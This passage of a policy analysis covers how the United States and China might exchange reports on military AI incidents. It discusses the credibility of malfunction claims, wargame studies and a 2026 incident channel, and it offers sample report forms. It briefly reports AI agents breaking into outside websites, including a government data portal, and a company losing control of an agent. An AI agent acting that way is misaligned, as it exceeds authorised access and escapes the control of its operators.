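The objection applies best to rules of conduct and to warnings such as "our boats fire only at fast craft", which tell an American captain how to approach safely. It applies less to a report on a test-range fault that both navies' software might share. China's navy also sends ships far from home to watch foreign exercises, which gives it a growing interest in safe encounters. Chinese opinion also varies, and in 2020 Senior Colonel Zhou Bo argued for confidence-building measures on military AI.

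### "The AI malfunctioned"

After the buoy sinks, A tells B that the software made a mistake. That may be true, but A could also have ordered the shooting to see how B would react, then blamed the software. Or A's commanders may have known that the boats were unreliable in low sun and sent them anyway, not minding if B's crews felt nervous. In that last case, A's report of a malfunction would be accurate but would hide a decision that B could justifiably resent.

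When human error causes an incident, the state can punish someone. India dismissed three officers after its stray missile flight, and Pakistan could see that it had. With an autonomous boat, there may be nobody to punish. In *Code, Command, and Conflict*, Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) call this problem "opaque accountability". When a system acts without human oversight, operators, commanders and developers can all distance themselves from the result. This makes blaming the system convenient for a state that is lying, and harder for an honest state to back up.

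Saying that the AI malfunctioned costs almost nothing, so the words alone should hardly change B's mind. Suppose B starts out 70 per cent sure that the shooting was an accident. It thinks that A would claim a malfunction after 95 per cent of real accidents, but also after 80 per cent of deliberate attacks. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80) ≈ 0.73.

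So the claim raises B's confidence that it was an accident from 70 to 73 per cent. Now suppose A orders every boat of that type back to port. If B thinks A would do this after 80 per cent of accidents but only 20 per cent of attacks, its confidence rises to about 92 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why B should look for conduct that an honest state would find much easier than a lying one would.

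Two shootings in the Persian Gulf show how much other factors affect whether a rival's account is believed. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles into the American frigate *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. Iraq apologised, called it a mistake and later agreed to pay about $27 million to the families. The Reagan administration accepted the explanation, although Iraq never let American investigators question the pilot. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Iran rejected the American claim that this was an accident and took the case to the International Court of Justice.

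The evidence from Iraq was, if anything, thinner. But Washington favoured Iraq in its war with Iran and did not want to fight Iraq. American ships had sunk Iranian ones less than three months before the airliner was shot down. A government is more likely to believe an accident claim if it wants a reason not to retaliate.

### Evidence that costs something

A quick message helps B avoid a hasty response, but it is weak evidence of innocence, since a state that planned the attack could have drafted its apology in advance. Speed also leads to honest mistakes, which can later look like lies. Hours after the *Vincennes* fired, Admiral William Crowe told reporters that the airliner had been descending towards the ship and outside its normal corridor. The Pentagon's investigation reported the following month that the ship's own recordings showed the airliner had been climbing inside the corridor.

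Halting similar systems is more persuasive, and B can watch it happen by radar and satellite. It also tests whether A's story is consistent, because A can hardly blame software that all 40 boats run and leave 39 of them on patrol. But a state that only wanted to sink one buoy and watch the reaction would lose little by keeping its boats in port for a few weeks. Halting the fleet during a crisis would be more convincing because A would be giving up more, but A would also be less willing to do it.

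Compensation can help settle a dispute, but it is weak evidence that an attack was accidental, because a large state can easily afford the sums whether or not the attack was deliberate. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States paid $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the victims and their families, but many in China still believed the attack was deliberate. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on the Iranian airliner, without admitting liability.

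The boat's logs would be better evidence if B could trust them. A could alter them, but it does not know exactly what B's sensors recorded, so an invented track might not match B's radar. Even a genuine log could show that the software classified the buoy as an attack craft but not why, and A might have trained the software to make that mistake. A's operators may also misunderstand their own boat. Horowitz and Scharre note that the people running automated systems have sometimes misjudged what those systems would do, and that an outside observer would find this much harder to predict.

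Disclosing weaknesses before an incident might help A more than anything it could do on the day. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, suggest that militaries disclose known weaknesses in system cards, documents that describe how an AI system performs. If one of these weaknesses later causes an incident, the claim of a malfunction may be more credible. If A had told B in April that its boats mistake floating objects for attackers in low sun, the sinking of a buoy in low sun in May would fit that warning.

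That gives A another reason to report hidden near-misses. If future credibility were worth 2 units to A, it would turn the loss of 1 in the model into a gain of 1. But the advance warning has two drawbacks. A dishonest state could disclose a weakness to have an excuse ready. An honest state would have to explain why it sent the boat out with its gun loaded despite knowing about the fault. B might well accept that the shooting was an accident but be angrier about the carelessness.

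### Wargames and surveys

Experiments on drones and AI weapons give some evidence of how B would react. The two most relevant wargames both included a shooting, but their players were not asked to decide whether a rival's claim of an accident was true.

Lin-Greenberg (2022) recruited 28 people with military experience for *Wargame of Drones* and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan the American response after a fictional state, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. The aircraft was a drone in four teams' scenario, while the other three teams faced the loss of a similar plane and its crew of four. None of the drone teams proposed military strikes, but all three of the other teams did.

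Seven games are a small sample, as Lin-Greenberg acknowledges. Still, if the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes anyway, the chance that those three would be exactly the ones with a dead crew is 1 in 35. He also surveyed 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

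The experiment did not test an accident claim, because Katunia's attack was openly hostile. It varied what the enemy hit, while an AI incident raises questions about who or what did the shooting. The result is still relevant to the buoy. B would probably respond mildly to the loss of a machine whether or not it believed A, so A's credibility matters most when people have died. This restraint also makes it less risky to attack a machine on purpose and call it a malfunction. Lin-Greenberg reports that in a separate wargame players were more likely to shoot down a rival's drones if they expected no retaliation. His drone teams still cared about the attack, and one threatened strikes if it happened again, which suggests that a second "malfunction" would draw a harsher response than the first.

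Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, built their wargame around an AI accident. They organised 214 national security experts into 48 teams that advised the American president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. The teams first recommended rules for a new AI system that defended a carrier group. The researchers told some teams that the system assessed threats with 70 to 85 per cent accuracy and others 95 to 99 per cent, and also varied how well its crew had trained. In the second stage, the system fired on Chinese maritime militia boats and caused many casualties. The teams then planned a response to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep things as they were.

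China's attitude had a significant effect on the experts' choices, but the accuracy and the training did not. With 48 teams, the study could have missed a modest effect. If the pattern holds, decision-makers pay more attention to what they think a rival wants than to technical facts about a weapon, and officials in Beijing would judge an American accident claim the same way.

Lamparth and colleagues told every team that its own side's weapon had not performed as intended. Nobody played the Chinese leaders who would have had to judge an American explanation. The list of responses included diplomacy and economic incentives but had no separate entries for halting the system, sharing its logs or compensating families, so the counts of chosen actions cannot show how many teams would have tried to convince China that it was an accident.

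Survey research mostly concerns other questions. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three experiments on a representative sample of Americans, varying how much autonomy a weapon had. They measured support for using force, trust in the systems, and how much people blamed drone operators when a mistake killed civilians. These measures don't show whether people would believe a foreign government. Samotin (2026) used a survey experiment to study whether militaries are prone to automation bias, or relying too much on a computer's recommendation. This bias could matter if B's software labelled the shooting an attack and its officers trusted the label over A's phone call, but the experiment concerns advice from one's own machine rather than a report from a rival.

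Nearly all this evidence also comes from the United States. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a cross-national survey experiment, notes that earlier studies relied almost entirely on American respondents and often used terrorists as the target. Chinese officers might react differently to an American apology.

A direct test would put the players on B's side. A rival's boat would fire on one of their ships, and the researchers would vary whether a person or an AI chose the target. They would also vary whether the rival says nothing, claims the attack was a mistake, or claims it was a mistake and recalls its other boats. With eight teams for each of the six versions, the test would need 48 teams, as many as Lamparth and colleagues recruited.

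Using language models as players would be cheaper, but when those researchers tried it with three OpenAI models, the simulated teams made much the same choices whether their members were supposed to be strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but somebody would have to compare them with human officers facing the same apology before anyone relied on them.

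## What have governments agreed, and does it cover military incidents?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither government has published rules for it, so a few short texts and officials' remarks are the only clues to whether it covers military incidents, such as a malfunctioning armed boat or a false intelligence report.

### From San Francisco to Beijing

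According to Fudan University, the official dialogue goes back to November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in San Francisco. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint document.

The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and China's foreign ministry brought officials responsible for science, economic planning, the internet and industry. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists no defence ministry from either country. The newsletter's author thinks China treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risks.

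On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met again in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this commitment, along with a line about developing military AI prudently and responsibly. The commitment does not require either government to tell the other when something goes wrong. The NORAD alarm of 1979 would not have violated it, because officers, not the computer, decided how to respond.

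Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the dialogue. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). His statement did not mention incidents or weapons. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had spoken of a "protocol" of best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Terrorists with a powerful model would threaten both countries, so this was easier to discuss than their own weapons.

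In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the two countries would hold their first AI talks under Trump before Xi's visit to Washington.

### The American proposal

On 20 September 2026, at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan, Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that he presented this as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty.

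Most of the people in the room were trade negotiators. Bessent came with Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, and met Vice Premier He Lifeng and China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang. Greer excluded export controls on AI chips, the subject China had most consistently wanted to reopen. China's account of the talks listed AI as a topic but did not address the proposal, and by the next day Beijing had not said whether it accepted.

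CNN published its story about the Chinese ship two days before the meeting, but the Americans seem to have been concerned with other failures. Stanciuc cites a Nikkei report that they planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. They also wanted AI laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

### Two versions of the September agreement

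Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House released the American text, a fact sheet titled *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the evening of the 25th. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI, and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the main points. Beijing did not immediately comment, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Xinhua published the Chinese version the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which the Chinese military's English website also carried.

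| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such item |

The two governments probably mean the same thing, even though the American text says "super intelligence." Trump adopted that term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and his administration applies it to AI in general. But the term usually means a system far more capable than any human, so a literal reading would exclude the software that mistook a buoy for an attacker, along with nearly every military system in use. A detailed agreement would need one definition.

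The Chinese text ends with an item on the armed forces, outside the numbered list containing the AI channel. The two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) gives no date for signing and does not mention AI. Xi had raised the subject during the visit, according to Geo News' *Xi calls for regular military dialogue with US to prevent crisis* (2026). Tulsa Today's reprint of the American points does not include the memorandum, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributes the plan to both governments and treats it as separate from the AI channel.

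This arrangement suggests that China, at least, expects its officers to discuss military accidents under the memorandum and its civilian officials to discuss AI. But the order of items in a press release is weak evidence, and neither text excludes military systems from the AI channel.

After the buoy was sunk, State A could plausibly use either route, because software failed and an armed vessel opened fire. If it used both, two agencies might send accounts that did not match. Each agency might also wait for the other to call if the rules were vague.

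The military memorandum could cover the buoy case without mentioning AI if it required a quick message after any unplanned use of force. But it would depend on military communication lines that China has sometimes refused to use. It would also do little for a case like the Chinese ship, where the intelligence staff who could trace the error to a chatbot might not be the officers in contact with Beijing.

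### What counts, and who answers?

The day after the summit, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other. In *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, which The Straits Times published before the leaders met again in November, the investor Stephen Wu was still asking whether an incident meant a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel.

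The threshold in the American proposal, as Stanciuc describes it, is broad enough to include a military accident. The near-boarding of the Chinese ship would surely qualify, and a sunken weather buoy might if it lay in disputed waters, but the fault on A's test range would not. Since the threshold depends on how serious the event was, near-misses that the other side never saw will mostly fall below it. The state that had the failure would be the first to judge whether it qualified, as under the 1971 nuclear agreement.

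Officials and commentators most often cite a civilian example. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, asked how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if such agents got into sensitive infrastructure.

A country under that kind of attack could not easily tell a company's runaway agent from a military cyber unit's agent, especially if both ran on the same model. So a channel limited to civilian incidents would raise military questions almost immediately. If the United States called to say that an American company had lost control of an agent, it would also be implying that its armed forces were not involved, and China would have to decide whether to believe that.

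Neither government has named the offices that will answer calls on the channel. Bessent negotiated it, but neither the Treasury nor a Chinese vice premier for the economy commands ships. If the calls go to their staffs, a warning about a drone boat would have to pass through at least one more ministry before it reached a captain. The Norwegian rocket notice of 1995 was most likely lost while being passed along in a similar way. An office in the White House could reach the Pentagon faster, but it would still need a Chinese counterpart with direct access to the armed forces.

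### Alerts and testing practices

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American description of the plan, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), carrying a Reuters report, describes a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, which is a form of incident notification. Bessent wanted the wider dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

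The plan does not explicitly mention safety reports. The nearest thing is that Bessent expects the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. This is much easier for a state than reporting a particular fault, because it can explain how it tests a system without admitting that any system has failed. Bessent was probably thinking of commercial products, since he referred to testing models before release, and armed forces field weapons rather than release them.

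The dialogue could still include safety reports or joint reviews if both sides wanted that, since "risks and benefits" excludes very little. Bessent also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. In the earlier Straits Times article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", though a channel for alerts would require far less than a treaty.

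### What did the leaders agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and added that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, reports that he summarized the agreement as a rule that no major military operation should start without human involvement.

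These versions differ in scope. If humans must take part in any military decision, A may not let its patrol boat fire by itself. If the rule covers only major operations, the boat may sink a buoy by itself. "Involved" is also vague, because an officer who switches the boat to automatic fire at dawn has been involved in whatever it shoots that morning.

China has not published any confirmation of a military agreement. In Global Times's account, taken from Xinhua, Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention weapons or the armed forces. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. What Bessent described is consistent with Xi's general principle, and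 Xi may well have agreed to it during the talks. But in 2024 Beijing published the commitment on nuclear weapons in its own words, so its silence this time is a reason for caution.

Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026) in the Epoch Times article *Bessent*. In September he had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

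Even a firm rule would not have prevented the near-miss with the Chinese ship or the strike on Minab, because people gave the orders in both cases. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make. He also complained that there were too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Exchanging reports on real failures would help supply them.

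A rule on human control might also discourage such reports. Suppose A and B both promise that a person will approve every shot, and A's boat then fires by itself. To report the incident honestly, A would have to admit to breaking a promise between presidents as well as to a software fault. A could leave the autonomy setting out of the report, but B would surely ask about it. The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing that a side that promptly reports a breach gets time to correct it before the other treats the agreement as broken.

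Meanwhile, armed forces are preparing to use more of these systems. Frudd reports that on 30 September, less than a week after Xi's visit to Washington ended, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand American military AI and drones.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could agree on a text there about the channel or human control, but Reuters expected them to also have to deal with the unfinished tariff cuts and the fate of the trade truce.

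### Wider agreements, and Russia

Several agreements on military AI include more countries, but none calls for its members to tell each other about incidents. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. They promise, among other things, to build systems that operators can switch off if the systems behave in unintended ways. This promise covers each state's own forces and does not oblige it to warn anyone else.

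The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits the same year, called REAIM, for Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The text from the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, comes nearest to an exchange because it encourages states to share information about how they oversee military AI, where national security allows. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it. In December 2024, the United Nations General Assembly voted 159 to 2 for a resolution asking the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI.

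| Text | Asks states to share incidents? | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | No | Joined | Joined | Not invited |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | No | Joined | Did not join | Did not join |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | No | Joined | Did not join | Did not join |
| UN resolution 79/239, 2024 | No | In favour | In favour | Against |
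| REAIM text, A Coruña, 2026 | No | Did not join | Did not join | Did not join |

China's record in the table is mixed, and the United States has also recently moved away from the process. Russia has stayed out of all five. It argues that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that any talks belong in the UN expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva. That group works by consensus, so Russia can block any result it dislikes. Russia objects to new forums and new rules in general, but it is unclear whether it would accept a narrow arrangement for reporting accidents.

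Trump has tried to bring Russia into talks with China on nuclear weapons. In September he called for arms control negotiations among the three countries, and after seeing Xi in Shenzhen he met Xi and Vladimir Putin together. Frudd reports no Russian commitment on AI from that meeting, and the new channel is bilateral. If a Russian drone boat fired on an American ship by mistake, Moscow could still explain itself without a new agreement on AI, using the leaders' hotline, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers or a naval attaché.

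## How could an exchange protect secrets and still be useful?

Washington and Beijing have announced a channel but have not published its rules. Researchers have developed several designs of their own, but most focus much more on urgent messages about AI in general than on hidden faults like the one on State A's test range, which A cannot report without revealing something secret.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has published two designs, and Karson Elmgren worked on both. Godek and Elmgren propose adapting the format of the 1998 US–China maritime consultations. A coordinating group led by appointed representatives would oversee military and non-military subgroups, with seats for technical officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists. Elmgren and Koh propose a lighter, voluntary channel between civilian agencies, with three tiers that govern when and how the two sides use it.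 Their preliminary text does not specify the tiers, but the tiers may follow the civilian distinction between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response.

*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* calls for governments to report serious failures within 48 hours. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published paired recommendations in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both had taken part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Jiang wants a military hotline for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Participants in the 2023 workshop hosted by OpenAI and a Berkeley lab suggested a database of security incidents caused by large AI models, but Shoker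 and colleagues did not settle its rules.

| Design | Events | Hosts | Speed | Readers | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing dialogue (Godek and Elmgren) | AI risks and incidents, military ones included | Military and civilian agencies | For the two sides to agree | Officials, industry, cybersecurity specialists | How much the armed forces would disclose |
| Civilian channel (Elmgren and Koh) | Urgent dangers to life or property | Diplomats and AI agencies | Faster than today's hotlines | Technical officials | Incidents that look like a state's deliberate act |
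| 48-hour proposal | Harm above fixed limits | National AI institutes | Two days | Developers from both countries | Near-misses |
| Military hotline (Jiang) | Military AI incidents | Armed forces | Before the other side retaliates | Military crisis staff | Whether China would answer |
| Incident database (Shoker and colleagues) | Security incidents involving large AI models | Possibly a multilateral body | No deadline | Participating laboratories and governments | What counts, and why anyone would report |

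### Which events qualify?

The limits in the 48-hour proposal are the easiest to apply. A government would report an AI failure that kills or seriously harms more than one person, costs more than $200,000, or disrupts critical infrastructure for over an hour. If Patriot counted as AI, the shooting that killed one US Navy pilot in 2003 would qualify only because the loss of his aircraft exceeded the cost limit. The sunken weather buoy would qualify only if it cost more than $200,000. The near-boarding of the Chinese ship would not qualify, because the limits cover only harm already done.

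Elmgren and Koh include events that merely endanger people or property, so the ship might have qualified while American aircraft were in the air. But they would use other channels for clearly adversarial incidents that can be attributed to a state. Armed Americans boarding a Chinese ship would look clearly adversarial to Beijing, and a call would be meant to correct that impression. Elmgren and Koh also leave out slow problems such as *drift*, in which a model gets worse as conditions move away from those it learned from. So if a boat recognised buoys slightly less well each month, the problem would not be reported through the channel until the boat fired.

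Other lists fit military failures no better. Shoker and colleagues distinguished dangerous new capabilities from large-scale misuse, but mistaking a buoy for an attacker fits neither category. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) names malfunctions as one of three shared risks but considers misuse by non-state actors the most promising place to start. Starting there is politically sensible because neither government would have to admit a fault in its own weapons, but it leaves failures in those weapons for later.

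Notifications and safety reports probably need separate tests. A state could send a notification if the other side's forces might soon see or be affected by the event and mistake it for a deliberate act. It could write a safety report if the same failure might lead anyone's weapons or commanders to use force by mistake. The buoy passes both tests, the fault on the range passes only the second, and a drone boat that breaks down in its own harbour passes neither.

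The two governments would have to write such tests together, which is why Godek and Elmgren put shared definitions first among the four functions of their dialogue. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports mutual reporting of safety incidents but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

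### Civilians or officers?

For the United States, Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with AI developers. For China, they suggest the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, the country's lead AI regulator. This would combine diplomats with people who understand the technology. But none of these agencies operates naval vessels, so a navy would have to report an incident to them before they could share it.

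The American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center offers a way to shorten that path. A State Department official directs it, and its deputy is a senior active-duty officer. For a similar AI centre, Elmgren and Koh propose a deputy from CAISI. A military deputy seems better for military incidents, because an officer can call a fleet headquarters and knows what to ask.

Godek and Elmgren would keep physical military incidents in defence channels, including the 1998 consultations and the Defense Telephone Link. People with maritime expertise would then handle the buoy case, but the political disputes that have interrupted those talks before could also interrupt the exchange. The Chinese ship case would be hard to assign because the error began in an analyst's chatbot and had physical effects only when aircraft took off. Each subgroup could reasonably expect the other to deal with it.

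Jiang's proposal for a military hotline suggests that at least some Chinese scholars disagree with American researchers, who tend to assume that China's armed forces would be the harder partner. On 16 September, in a speech that mentioned AI, China's defence minister, Dong Jun, urged governments to strengthen "risk assessment, experience sharing" and rules (The Straits Times, *China defence minister urges nations to step up AI oversight*). The speech commits him to very little, but American officers could quote it to their Chinese counterparts.

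### What would each side owe the other?

None of these designs would punish a government for staying silent. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the official channel has no enforcement or verification either, so she judges it as a confidence-building measure rather than as arms control.

In their July article for Brookings, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander propose that each side describe its own tests and remedies without negotiating or making this depend on what the other does. The two sides would also get in touch between meetings when something urgent happened. This approach suits notifications, because A gains by explaining the buoy even if B never explains anything. It works badly for hidden near-misses, where each state may do best by reading the other's reports and sending none, so Cai's principle of reciprocity fits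 those better. The two sides could also commit to meeting without specifying exactly what they must share, as in the 1972 agreement, which required a yearly review but never defined "appropriate information".

Membership raises a similar problem. Elmgren and Koh would include only the United States and China, because they lead in advanced AI and a small group is easier to coordinate. The argument about leadership is weaker for weapons, because the software that steers a drone boat can be much simpler than a leading chatbot, and many navies can buy it. Shoker and colleagues thought incident sharing might need a multilateral body like the emergency teams that handle computer break-ins. Cai objects to a closed club of technological powers. More members would help disguise who sent a report but would also create more chances for a leak. It may be sensible to keep notifications between the two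 states concerned and share only general lessons more widely.

The 48-hour deadline suits neither kind of message. B's commander may have to decide about the buoy within minutes, while A's engineers may need months to find the cause. The proposal would also have developers from both countries review the reports, which is risky for weapons. Developers understand the software well, but the people who build B's boats are the ones A would least want to see its faults.

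Yet readers without technical knowledge would be of little use. MacCarthy and Schonander say the 2024 talks in Geneva went wrong partly because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the discussion turned to trade. Test engineers from each navy, accompanied by a diplomat, would be better suited to reading a safety report.

### What protection costs

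A can hold a report back until it has repaired its boats, but if B's boats have the same fault, the delay leaves B at risk. Suppose one of B's boats has a 0.5 per cent chance each week of shooting something it shouldn't. The risk is about 3 per cent over a six-week repair, but about 23 per cent if A needs a year to retrain its software. A could immediately ask B's captains to keep 500 metres away from its boats at all hours, without mentioning the sun. That would protect B's crews from A's boats but wouldn't reduce the risk from B's own.

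A deadline would limit the delay. Security researchers who find a flaw in commercial software often give its maker 90 days before they publish, which works because the maker cannot stop them. In the exchange, however, nobody could publish A's fault over A's objection, so a fault that A never manages to repair might never appear in any report.

Removing the place and the software version from the buoy report loses little useful information, because B can learn the lesson from "low sun, short waves" without the coordinates. The loss is greater when the fault lies in a part that both navies bought from the same supplier. B would want to know that at once, but A doesn't want to hand over a list of its suppliers.

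Shoker and colleagues mention encryption among the methods other industries use. One such technique, *private set intersection*, fits this problem. Each side enters its list of components in encrypted form, and both learn only which items appear on both lists. B could cheat by entering every camera on the market, which would reveal every camera on A's list. Limiting the length of the lists would make this harder.

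A can also report a *failure class*, a general description that covers many similar cases. How much is lost depends on how general the description is. Suppose B's engineers can test ten kinds of object in five kinds of light and four sea states, for a total of 200 combinations.

| What A reports | Combinations B has to test |
|---|---|
| A buoy with a mast, in low sun and short waves | 1 |
| Small floating objects in low sun (three kinds of object, any sea state) | 12 |
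| The software sometimes misidentifies objects | 200 |

The middle description looks like the best compromise. B's engineers can run all 12 tests on their own range in a few days. B's naval planners, who want to fool A's boats, would have to try the combinations at sea near armed craft, because they have none of A's boats to test. A is less protected if both navies' software fails in the same way, because B could then rehearse on its own boats.

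A *neutral receiver*, perhaps an institute in a third country, could help when A doesn't know whether B shares its fault, although it could not hide A's identity when only two states take part. Both states could deposit their reports with the institute, which would release a report only if the other state had reported the same failure. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic described this kind of arrangement, an information escrow, in a 2012 law review article. Neither navy would then expose a weakness that the other lacks. But B would get no warning of a failure it has not yet had, which is when a warning would be most useful. The institute would also hold reports of both navies' worst faults, which would make it a target for spy services.

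Officers could also meet to talk through their failures without handing over documents. Shoker and colleagues note that some incident sharing could be as simple as an informal meeting. B's analysts would have no exact figures to put in a database, and A could decide how much more to say based on B's questions. But an engineer who was not in the room would have to work from a colleague's notes, taken through an interpreter. Less detail would be lost if each side brought an engineer. Talks without documents probably work best for events that both sides saw, because each can check what it heard against its own records.

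### Two short forms

Elmgren and Koh suggest building a template from existing ones, such as the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents. Those templates serve mainly civilian purposes. A duty officer whose forces may be about to clash with another navy needs a much shorter template that can be sent before anyone knows the cause.

The notification below therefore has no field for the cause. It starts with a status, and most of the terms for it come from Jiang's proposal. According to The Straits Times, his hotline would let a government say that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. None of these terms fits the Chinese ship, because commanders ordered the operation and believed they had good reason to. The form needs a fourth status, "ordered in error".

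Here is how Washington might have filled it in during the hour after officials stopped the boarding. The wording is invented, but the facts come from the press accounts.

| Field | What Washington could have said | What it would have withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Ordered in error, now cancelled | Who gave the order |
| Event | US forces prepared to stop a Chinese ship because of a false report | The supposed cargo and the intelligence behind the claim |
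| Still under way? | No aircraft or boarding team is approaching the ship | Units, bases and routes |
| AI involved? | Yes, in preparing the report | The chatbot and the command that used it |
| Request | Please tell the ship's master to continue his voyage | Nothing |
| Next message | Within 24 hours, from a named officer | Nothing |

If the boarding had begun, or the ship's crew had reported American aircraft closing in, this message would have helped both countries, and its gaps would hardly have mattered. China would have had an explanation before deciding how to respond, and the United States would have had a better chance of avoiding a clash.

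But officials halted the operation before anything happened on the water, and the ship sailed on, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. If nobody on board had noticed anything, the message would have revealed a planned armed boarding to Beijing. In that case, Washington would have done better to keep the form ready but not send it. Its silence did have a drawback once the story reached the press.

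The safety report has room for a cause and a remedy.

| Field | What Washington could have said | What it would have withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Failure class | A chatbot combined several sources and drew a false conclusion about a cargo | The model and the material it misidentified |
| Conditions | An analyst asked it about information on a ship's manifest | How the United States got that information |
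| Why checks failed | AI also put the report into the standard format, and readers did not know it had supplied the conclusion | Names, commands and the steps of approval |
| How someone caught it | Officials looked at the report again before the operation | How long approval takes |
| Remedy | Label conclusions that come from AI, and compare them with the original sources before forces move | Which commands have not complied |
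| State of repair | In force from a given date | Results of internal inspections |

The remedy is also invented. No official has announced one, and CNN's sources said the military had no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection. An accurate entry under "state of repair" might therefore have been "not yet". The United States might also have had to investigate before it could fill in the field on failed checks.

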